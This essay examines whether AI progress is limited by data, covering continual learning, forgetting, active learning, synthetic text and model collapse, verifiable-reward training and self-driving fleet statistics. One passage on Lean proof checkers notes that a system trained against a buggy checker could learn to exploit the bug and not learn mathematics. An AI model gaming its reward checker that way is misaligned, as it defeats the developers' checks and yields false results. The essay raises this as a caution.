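Some changes that happen after a system is in use are easy to keep up with. In *Data-Centric Governance*, McGregor and Hostetler (2023) imagine a company whose app recognises photographs. Whenever a major new phone comes out, the company uses it to photograph a standard set of subjects and adds the pictures to its training and test data. Nobody could have taken those pictures before the phone existed, but the company doesn't need them until people start buying the phone.

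Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis of 2024 implies that a learner would need to keep learning even if the world never changed. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, and Khurram Javed is his former student. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argues that the world must be far more complex than any agent in it, because it contains many other agents. Any agent can therefore only approximate the world roughly. The best approximation is tuned to the part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to learn again when it moves to another part.

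Suppose a delivery robot can store detailed maps of only 50 streets in a city of 5,000. A fixed choice of streets covers 1% of the city. If the robot works in one small district for a week at a time, it can do much better by replacing its maps every Monday, even if no street ever changes. But if each delivery goes to a street picked at random from the whole city, replacing the maps doesn't help. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) note in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that an agent with limited memory may do just as well by ignoring new information when every part of the past is equally informative about the future. So the hypothesis requires recent experience to be a better guide than older experience, as well as a world too big to store.

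Kumar and colleagues split such an agent's error into forgetting, which they define as losing information that would have helped with later predictions, and implasticity, which is failing to take in useful information when it arrives. On this definition, the robot adds nothing to its forgetting error by deleting the map of a district it will never visit again. But an agent that stops learning incurs implasticity error for as long as useful information keeps arriving.

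Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, make the hypothesis more formal by treating the agent as a program that runs inside a simulated world. The program occupies a finite part of an unlimited world, so the world is always bigger, however large the agent grows. Their measure of how well it adapts, interactivity, is

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}),$$

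where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's behaviour, and the second term allows that program to use the agent's past. An agent that repeats one action forever scores almost nothing because its future is simple. One that acts at random also scores almost nothing, since its past is no help in predicting its future. A high score requires complicated behaviour that past experience makes predictable.

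They prove that an agent which tries to maximise a practical version of this score is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. But that version compares the prediction errors of a frozen predictor with those of one that keeps learning, so an agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero by construction. The theorem shows that the measure rewards continued learning, but not that a pill inspector or a translation program has to keep learning to do its job well.

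*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which large models will converge on a shared picture of reality. If that picture became accurate enough, agents could train in a learned simulator and work in the real world straight away. But even a perfect model of how roads work would not include the barrier that workers put up this morning. A car can detect the barrier or read a traffic notice about it, and neither requires changing the model. Sutton's best examples are things that nobody can look up, such as the friction and wear in a particular robot's motors.

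### Learning after release

According to *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), developers usually train an agent and then stop its learning before deployment. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton complains that a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change while it talks to people. The interviewer points out that assistants store memories about their users and adapt within a conversation, but Sutton replies that this doesn't change the weights. He is right, but a stored note is enough for a fact such as a customer's nut allergy. Notes are less useful for physical skills such as riding a bicycle, which nobody learns by reading about balance.

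In 2025, Sutton and David Silver, who worked on the game-playing program AlphaGo, argued that AI agents should learn mainly from experience, meaning data they produce by interacting with their surroundings. They claimed that progress from human data alone was already slowing, according to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*. They wanted a source of data that improves as the agent does, and predicted that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data", as quoted in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). In a talk covered by Physics World, Silver compared current training to cramming for an exam and the new approach to a baby exploring its world.

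AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs and won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad after further reinforcement learning, in which it learned from its own attempts. This is good evidence that systems can learn this way on tasks with checkable answers. A proof checker quickly and reliably shows whether a proof is correct, and a failed proof does no harm. Doctors find out much later whether a treatment worked, and they can't try ten treatments on the same patient to see which is best.

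Continued training can also make a model worse at tasks it has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model with two inputs might predict $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at 1. It correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1. It is then trained only on a new case, where the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Training raises $w_1$ to 3 but leaves $w_2$ at 1, because the second input is zero. The model now gets the new case right but answers 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both cases, and training would have found them if the old case had stayed in the training data.

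Engineers can prevent much forgetting by storing old data and training on it again, but the more they keep, the more storage and computation this takes. Kumar and colleagues report that existing methods dealt with forgetting on standard tests, but needed too much computation for most real uses. They also find the tests unrealistic. One test suddenly rearranges the pixels of every image, and the usual scores reward an agent for remembering everything, whether or not it will be useful again.

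A model can also lose plasticity, meaning that it gets worse at learning new things after long training. Lewandowski and colleagues tested this with agents that saw only their own actions and had to keep producing behaviour that was new but learnable. Deep networks with the usual nonlinear units collapsed on this task. Deep linear networks, which can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, kept producing such behaviour and did better with more layers. But linear networks can't represent many of the patterns that a vision system needs, so they are a poor substitute for most uses. The experiment was also artificial, so it is weak evidence of how a large language model or a household robot would fare.

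Sutton said in an interview that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm named continual backprop. This is partly a sales pitch, because he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, and an investment firm published the interview. Seedat and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current agents still struggled to keep old knowledge while taking in new information. Levandowski, D'Eramo and colleagues wrote in *RL in Big Worlds*, the announcement of an August 2026 workshop, that they hoped to enable learning during use "one day".

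Developers can avoid most of these problems by collecting data from the system in use, training a new version separately, and testing it before release. McGregor and Hostetler recommend this to resolve what they call the data paradox, in which developers need data from real use to build a system fit for it. A team starts with substitute data and a narrow task, then widens the task as real data arrive. Google, for example, ran a telephone answering service from 2007 to 2010 mainly to collect speech for its transcription software. In an invented example, a company with data from one country sells its device only there and runs pilots in the other 29 countries it wants to enter.

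Releasing separate versions also makes testing easier. By Strigini's reasoning, a car that changed its own model after every trip would never build up a safety record. But a fleet with monthly updates can repeat a newly discovered mistake for up to a month, while a car that learned immediately might make it only once.

Learning from experience usually also means trying actions whose results are unknown. Experimenting was the quick way to open the combination lock, and a wrong button did no harm, but experimenting in a car can be dangerous. A car that makes five steering decisions a second, one in a hundred of them at random, makes 180 random decisions an hour. Most would do little harm on an empty road, but one could send the car towards a cyclist. Engineers can limit the car to small variations or have it practise on a closed course, but then it doesn't learn what happens outside those limits.

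### Finding the missing data on the spot

The robot that leaned over to look for a block was collecting data it lacked. In a position paper, Seedat and colleagues argue that AI agents should do this much more widely. Their "data-savvy" agent would find and collect data, work out what is wrong with them, create tests for itself and update its knowledge as conditions change. They distinguish this from active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label, because it usually assumes that someone has already gathered the examples. Retrieval is also different, they say, because a language model looks things up in an existing collection. Their agent would have to discover that a useful database exists, get permission to use it or, when no data exist, design an experiment with a scientist.

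They also want agents to understand why data are missing. A healthcare agent might fill in missing blood pressure readings with the population average. If the readings tend to be missing for the sickest patients, a model trained on the filled-in data will underestimate the risk of death. A gap in stock prices may mean that a computer failed or that the exchange halted trading.

Seedat and colleagues discuss the objection that agents will learn to handle data as their reasoning improves. They reply that reasoning can't make up for missing or unreliable data. They are right about facts that nobody could deduce, such as the result of an untried chemical reaction. But better reasoning would help an agent notice that a reading is missing for a reason, which is one of the skills they ask for, so progress in reasoning and progress in handling data overlap more than their reply suggests. The paper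 presents no experiments. Its proposal also takes time, so it suits a chemist's assistant that can wait a week for a laboratory result better than a car that must react immediately to a horse running towards it.

Krinkin and colleagues propose keeping people in the system permanently. In what they call co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence, people and machines teach each other and develop together, and either may carry out a given mental task. Their example is a system for assessing stress from involuntary movements of the arms and legs. A device developed at Saint Petersburg Electrotechnical University records the movements, and an AI system plots them and picks out fragments typical of people with a certain condition or neurological disease. Specialists link these fragments to stages of the disease, periods of treatment and features of the patient's body. They adjust the treatment, develop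 new ways to diagnose the disease, and label the data so that the system can train again.

This loop could produce data that nobody could have collected beforehand. Doctors can't label a pattern of movement until someone has noticed it, and the machine might detect one that they would miss. The doctors supply the medical meaning, which the recordings don't contain. But the system still learns from labelled examples, as Ng's pill inspector does, so it depends on data just as the approach the paper criticises does. If data on complex processes were impossible to collect, as the paper claims, it isn't clear how adding doctors would solve the problem.

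They also give no evidence that the method works. They don't report how many patients took part, how accurate the system was, or whether any diagnosis improved. A fair test would compare the doctors and the system working together with each working alone, on new patients, and repeat the comparison after several rounds to see whether both had improved. Krinkin and Shichkina also point out that people get tired, so someone who starts out better than the machine at a task may be worse after a long shift. Their design therefore monitors the people as well and reassigns their work when necessary.

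People can also help without being part of every decision, as the remote staff who assist robotaxis do. Suppose 1,000 warehouse robots each need one minute of help every two hours. That comes to 500 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about eight people working without breaks. But the requests may not be spread evenly. If a supplier changes its packaging and every robot gets stuck on it within ten minutes, helping them all in that time would take 100 people.

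## Can selection, reuse and machine-made text make up for missing data?

When a supplier's new packaging stops 1,000 warehouse robots, a few hundred well-chosen examples may be enough to get them working again. The data-centric camp's strongest reply to its critics, which starts from cases like this, is that the amount of data a system needs depends on the task, the examples developers choose and what the model already knows. Language models are a good test of this reply because their developers have come closest to using up a whole kind of data.

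### Choosing which examples to label

Suppose Ng's pill inspectors have a million photographs sorted by scratch length, and an expert who judges scratches consistently but can't say where the limit lies. If the expert labels randomly chosen photographs, 1,000 labels will narrow the limit down to a range of about 2,000 photographs. If the expert always labels the middle photograph of the range still in doubt, each label halves the range, and 20 labels find the limit exactly.

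Active learning applies this idea to less tidy problems. In 2025, Markus Krause and Nancy Chang of Google described an experiment on detecting advertisements that break the rules. A language model first sorted the adverts into acceptable and unacceptable. Software then looked for very similar adverts that the model had sorted differently. Experts labelled those, and the model trained on the new labels before the next round. Fewer than 500 expert labels replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, and agreement with the experts rose by up to 65%. The experiment changed both the labellers and the way adverts were chosen, so some of that gain probably came from the better labellers.

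Google already had the adverts and the inspectors already had the photographs, but both lacked labels. Active learning can greatly reduce the cost of labelling, but it can't select a photograph that nobody took. It can also miss a rare case that is in the collection if the model is confidently wrong about it and so doesn't select it for labelling.

### Throwing data away

Language models learn from text that mostly needs no labels, so their developers select data by discarding some of it. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Max Marion's team, who scored web text by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts it. The team got the best results by discarding half of the text left after the usual cleaning, keeping a tenth of the original collection. A perplexity filter can't easily distinguish rubbish from rare but genuine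 text, because a language model predicts both badly.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured what better data have contributed to pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. They trained small models using combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they amount to a factor of about 44.

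This is strong evidence for data-centric AI, but not all of it is evidence for selection. The 2019 collection contained only about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words, averaging about 0.8 English words each), taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later collections drew on the whole internet, so some of the gain came from having more text to choose from. Patel and Han also expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good. A strict filter leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, rougher collection. They add that much of the work on models went into making huge training runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure.

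### What the model already knows

After broad pretraining, a model may need very few examples of a new task. In 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single math problem. The model had already been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. It attempted the problem repeatedly, and the training procedure rewarded correct final answers. Its score on a test of 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as when it was trained on about 1,200 problems instead.

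The model can't have learned that much mathematics from one problem. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in the same year that a larger model from the same family gained 21.4 percentage points on this test with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Random rewards did little to improve models from other families. The Qwen models evidently had most of the ability already, and the extra training brought it out.

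Transfer of this kind moves the need for data to pretraining, where it is easier to meet because developers can use almost any text or picture. A factory with 50 photographs of defective phones benefits because the ordinary photographs used in pretraining are full of edges, reflections and scratches. Sensor records of a chemical spill have much less in common with general pretraining data, so pretraining would do less to reduce the number of examples needed.

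### Has the text run out?

Villalobos and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. They forecast that language models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Villalobos and colleagues base their estimate on Google's index, which contains roughly 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text a page and four bytes a token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation of the uncertainty in each number gives a middle estimate of 510 trillion and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then assume that only 10–40% of this text is good enough to use, but that developers can use it several times. For 2028, they project an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

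The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the stock of 400 trillion after 4.2 years, in 2028, the middle of the forecast. If the stock were three times as large, they would reach it only 15 months later, so the forecast depends much more on the growth rate than on the size of the internet.

*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) repeats the 400 trillion figure as a limit on high-quality text, but the figure already includes reuse. The paper says that overtraining, which it describes as excessive reuse of data, could make the text run out sooner, in 2026. Overtraining normally means training a model on more text than is most efficient for its size, because a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run. This does use up text sooner, and Patel and Han write that the leading models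 are overtrained by a factor of up to 100.

The forecast period has now begun, and progress in pretraining hasn't stalled. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of the models' perplexity on a fixed test fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. The test consists of material from OpenAI's own codebase, so it is a better guide to how well the models predict code than to how well they predict text in general. The trend alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from data.

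### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to stretch a limited stock is to train on it more than once. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula to many training runs. If a model reads $U$ tokens of text $m$ times, this is worth about as much as reading

$$U\left(1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-(m-1)/15.4}\right)\right)$$

tokens once.

| Number of readings | Worth as much new text as |
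|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the original |
| 10 | 7.8 times the original |
| 40 | 15.2 times the original |

Training a model four times on the same text is almost as good as training it once on four times as much text, but the benefit levels off at the equivalent of about 16 times as much text, no matter how long training continues. Villalobos and colleagues assume at most a fivefold gain, because larger gains would require so many repetitions that training would be very inefficient.

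Developers may be able to train models that learn more from the same data. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained small models on 200 million tokens and averaged the predictions of several of them. They also penalised large weights much more heavily than usual, which discourages memorisation. They estimated that the best combination could match their standard method with about a fifth of the data. However, such a penalty may make it harder for models to learn rare facts, since Feldman argues that a model has to memorise what it sees only once.

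### When models learn from models

A language model can also rewrite existing text, for instance by turning a rambling web page into questions and answers. In 2025, Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to compare mixtures of natural and machine-made text. Training on rewritten web text alone was no better than training on natural text. But when the amount of training data was large, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style text that another model had written from scratch did notably worse in many subjects.

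Rewriting adds no facts, but a 2023 experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li suggests that it helps models recall the facts they were trained on. They trained models on biographies of invented people and then asked questions about some of those people. Models trained on one version of each biography answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, compared with over 96% for models trained on several versions with different words and sentence orders. Rewriting may therefore help with the facts that Calderon and colleagues found large models had stored but often couldn't recall.

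The best-known objection to machine-made text comes from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, generated new text with it, trained the next model on that text, and so on. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In this decline, which they call model collapse, rare material disappears first, and the output eventually bears little resemblance to the original data.

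The supermarket scale shows how the rare cases get lost. Its 10,000 real photographs would include about 190 of the 300 oddities. Suppose an image generator trains on these photographs and produces 10,000 new pictures, with each oddity as likely to appear as it was in the photographs, and each later generator trains on the previous one's pictures in the same way. An oddity with one photograph has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first new set, in which case no later generator can learn it. About 141 oddities remain after one round, 71 after five and 44 after ten.

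The loss happens because each set replaces the one before. If staff keep the real photographs and add the generated ones, all 190 oddities stay in the collection. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the difference mathematically in 2024 for a simple kind of model. Estimating an average shows the idea. Each round produces a new batch of numbers scattered around the latest estimate, and a batch's own average is off by a random error with variance $v$. If every batch replaces the last, the errors pile up, and after $n$ rounds the estimate has variance $nv$. If all the batches stay, the batch from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the collection. It shifts the estimate by $1/i$ of its error, which adds $v/i^2$ to the variance. The total is

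$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v.$$

After 100 rounds, the variance is 100 times that of the first estimate if each batch replaces the last, and 1.6 times if the batches accumulate.

In the same year, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved, also for simple models, that machine-made data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, even if they make up only 1% of the total. This result is more pessimistic than Gerstgrasser's but doesn't contradict it, because Dohmatob's group uses "collapse" to mean that the error stops falling, not that it keeps growing. Similarly, if 1% of the numbers in a collection are too high by 10, the average will be too high by 0.1 however large the collection gets. Developers can tolerate a small remaining error for many purposes, and they can reduce it by checking the machine-made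 data.

None of these methods recovers the 110 oddities missing from the real photographs. A generator might produce some of them by combining things from its training data, but a person or another system would still have to check whether they were realistic.

### Paying experts

AI companies now also pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write examples and grade answers. Mercor, which recruits such specialists, said in 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. If they wrote 1,000 words an hour, a trillion new tokens would take 800 million hours and cost about $68 billion. At that price, experts can't replace the internet as a source of text, but they can supply things it lacks, such as a radiologist's running commentary on a difficult X-ray. It therefore makes sense to hire them to fill narrow gaps that somebody has already identified.

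### When a program can check the answer

For some tasks, a computer can check the answer. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 do. A program either passes or fails its tests. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language.

Reinforcement learning turns such a checker into a source of training data. The model makes $k$ attempts at a task, and the checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. One common method then compares each attempt with the average,

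$$A_i = r_i - \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_k}{k},$$

and adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four of 16 attempts pass, each of the four gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore need tasks at the edge of what the model can do, which is active learning again, except that the labels cost only computing time.

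In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning, with no human-written solutions at that stage, had raised a model's score on a US school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Yang Yue and colleagues later found that such models solved more problems before reinforcement learning than after it if they had enough tries, sometimes hundreds per problem. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

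By 2026, AI systems were producing answers that no human had recorded. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those a standard technique gives. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years working towards a proof, said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another central conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the two proofs establish bounds of different strength.

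The systems still drew on a vast record of human mathematics, including definitions, techniques and earlier theorems. But the proofs themselves weren't in the training data or in older papers. Yue's result may still be right about the models tested. But if a model would need a billion tries to find a proof before training and a hundred afterwards, it has in practice gained an ability.

The checker seems to matter a great deal. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that by 20 November no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, whereas several without one had. The apparent proof of the Riemann Hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, far more than a mathematician could check by hand. However, reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the checker, including any false proofs that a flawed checker accepts.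 Past bugs in Lean allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and a system trained against such a version could learn to use the bug instead of learning mathematics.

### How far the gains extend

The gains from this kind of training go beyond mathematics. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. The report attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, which had learned to reason at length before answering. The tests were set up differently, so small gaps may mean little.

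Epoch AI found a similar pattern on its index, which combines many benchmarks. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But a separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, so something else may also have contributed.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train, and that Kaplan attributes this efficiency to algorithmic progress. But researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a model needs to reach the same level, and this measure can include gains from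 better data. Patel and Han's experiment shows that better data can reduce the computing needed more than better models do. Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify as progress in either algorithms or data, since it is an algorithm whose main product is new training data.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

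Those tasks have checkable answers, so the models could practise on similar ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement. Models designed new evaluations for AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

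Part of the difficulty is the time it takes to find out whether an attempt succeeded. A software test that runs in ten seconds can check 8,640 attempts a day on one machine, while doctors may wait years to learn whether one treatment worked. A robot can often detect within a minute whether it has put a block in the right box, but unless it practises in simulation, it has to fetch the block before trying again.

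Other outcomes can't be checked at all. If a mayor evacuates a town and the river stays within its banks, nobody can rerun the night to find out whether a different decision would have been better. Developers can train a second model to check such decisions by imitating expert judgement, but that model needs recorded judgements to learn from, and there may be none for a kind of emergency that has never happened before.

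## What did billions of miles of driving data achieve?

Self-driving is the largest attempt so far to collect enough data to cover nearly all of the long tail of rare situations. Much of the data costs little to collect, because people who buy cars with cameras drive them anyway. In January 2026, Tesla CEO Elon Musk wrote that safe driving without supervision needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data", because reality has such a long tail. He was joining an argument about whether the chip maker Nvidia could catch up with Tesla, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Electrek (2026) notes that his earlier figure was 6 billion.

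Neither 6 billion nor 10 billion miles is a natural threshold. If the tail of rare situations follows a power law with exponent 2, going from 6 to 10 billion miles reduces the probability of meeting a new situation by about 23%, and the next 4 billion miles reduce it by less. How many miles are enough depends on how low the car's failure rate must be and how well it handles situations it has never met.

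### How a fleet finds unusual cases

Carmakers train on only some of the miles their customers drive. Cars send back short clips when something looks unusual, because most driving is uneventful and uploading all of it would be far too expensive. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the process in a 2021 talk. His team had written 221 triggers for sending clips, including one for when the camera and radar readings didn't match and another for when an object flickered in and out of the system's view. The team also ran new models in the background in customers' cars, collected clips of the models' mistakes, labelled the clips and trained again. After seven rounds, they had a million clips of about ten seconds each.

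At 30 miles an hour, a million such clips cover about 83,000 miles, although the fleet had driven billions. Tesla's training set must be much larger by now, but a fleet's mileage still measures how much driving the company could search for unusual cases, which can be thousands of times more than the driving it trains on.

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes a similar loop in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A separate AI system, the Critic, reviews millions of miles of driving a week for problems ranging from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Riders and local people also report problems. Software labels the relevant recordings, and engineers retrain the models and test them in simulation before release.

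A big fleet is very good at finding rare events. In spring 2026, Tesla's customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with its software switched on. At that rate, drivers would encounter a once-in-10-million-mile event about a thousand times a year, and a once-in-a-billion-mile event about ten times a year. But a car sends back a clip only if the event sets off a trigger. If the software misreads a road sign and the driver happens to do the same thing as the software, nothing looks unusual and no clip is sent.

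Another advantage of supervised driving is that a person corrects the software in situations it got itself into, as with Ross and colleagues' racing kart. But if a driver grabs the wheel as the car drifts towards a kerb, nobody finds out whether the car would have corrected itself. These records are therefore better for training than for proving that the car is safe without supervision.

### Tesla after ten billion miles

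Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system passed 10 billion miles, the amount of data Musk said unsupervised self-driving needed, on 4 May 2026, according to a Chinese news item, 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026). Carscoops gives the total that week as 10.03 billion miles, 3.7 billion of them in cities. At 29 million miles a day, the total would have reached about 16 billion by early December.

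People drove all of these miles with FSD (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states in a footnote that the system "does not make the vehicle autonomous". The company's chart adds miles on version 11 and earlier to miles on version 12 and later, so the total includes driving by software that Tesla has since replaced. Recordings of that driving can still be useful for training, but they are poor evidence of how the current software drives. The total also does not show how much of the driving data Tesla kept. Musk called the driving "training data", but nobody outside the company can check this claim.

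Owners still had to supervise their cars after the mark had passed, though Tesla had already started running driverless taxis. The company launched a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports that customers had travelled 2.5 million miles by 22 July, but only 380,000 of them without a monitor. The unsupervised total reached 1 million miles in early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* by Dow (2026). It was close to 2 million at the end of that month and growing by at least 10% a week, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* by 苏 (2026).

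On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that this may include rides with monitors, or tests before the paid service began. A total of 2 million miles growing by 10% a week would have reached 4.7 million by then, and would have had to grow by nearly 20% a week to reach 10 million, but this calculation doesn't settle whether those rides or tests were counted.

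Tesla's AI chief told investors in July that the driverless cars had had "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That claim depends on what counts as notable. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a newsletter writer critical of Tesla, counts the crashes reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Driverless Teslas had 24 crashes, with three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Teslas with a monitor in the car had another 19.

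Many of these crashes were probably minor, because companies have to report any contact that causes, or is alleged to cause, damage or injury. In one report, listed in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a car drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles an hour, and a rider later said they had sought medical care. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service at about 5 miles an hour or less, as Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports, and the two with injuries happened during tests at higher speeds with a test driver.

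Both favorable and unfavorable comparisons between Tesla's cars and human drivers have been flawed. Tesla says that cars using FSD (Supervised) have a major collision every 5.3 million miles, compared with every 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Experts cited by 新浪汽车 object that Tesla and NHTSA count collisions differently. Tesla's figure also covers software supervised by a person, so it doesn't measure how safe the software would be alone. The 新浪汽车 article also reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crash about four times as often as human drivers, based on 14 crashes in 800,000 miles. That comparison is just as doubtful if it counts every reported collision for the robotaxis, however minor, but only police-reported crashes for human drivers.

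The public records are also incomplete. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three deadly crashes for which companies' filings listed one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems as switched on. Much of the federal record is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether a crash involved an unfamiliar situation, a familiar one that the software got wrong, or a driver who had stopped paying attention.

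Musk told shareholders in December that he was 99% confident driverless Teslas would work "everywhere on Earth next year". For now, Cybercabs run only inside mapped boundaries (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). Reaching ten billion supervised miles doesn't seem to have made much difference, since Tesla's driverless service began before that mark and still covered only parts of a few cities seven months after it.

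### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has driven far fewer miles, but without a person at the wheel. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million such miles up to June 2026, about a third of them in Phoenix, and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
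| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. There were 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than expected, and 86% fewer with cyclists.

Waymo's crash data comes from its reports to NHTSA, and the data for human drivers comes from police records. Human drivers don't report every crash, so the analysis raises their injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. It leaves out human driving on motorways. It also gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. Waymo publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

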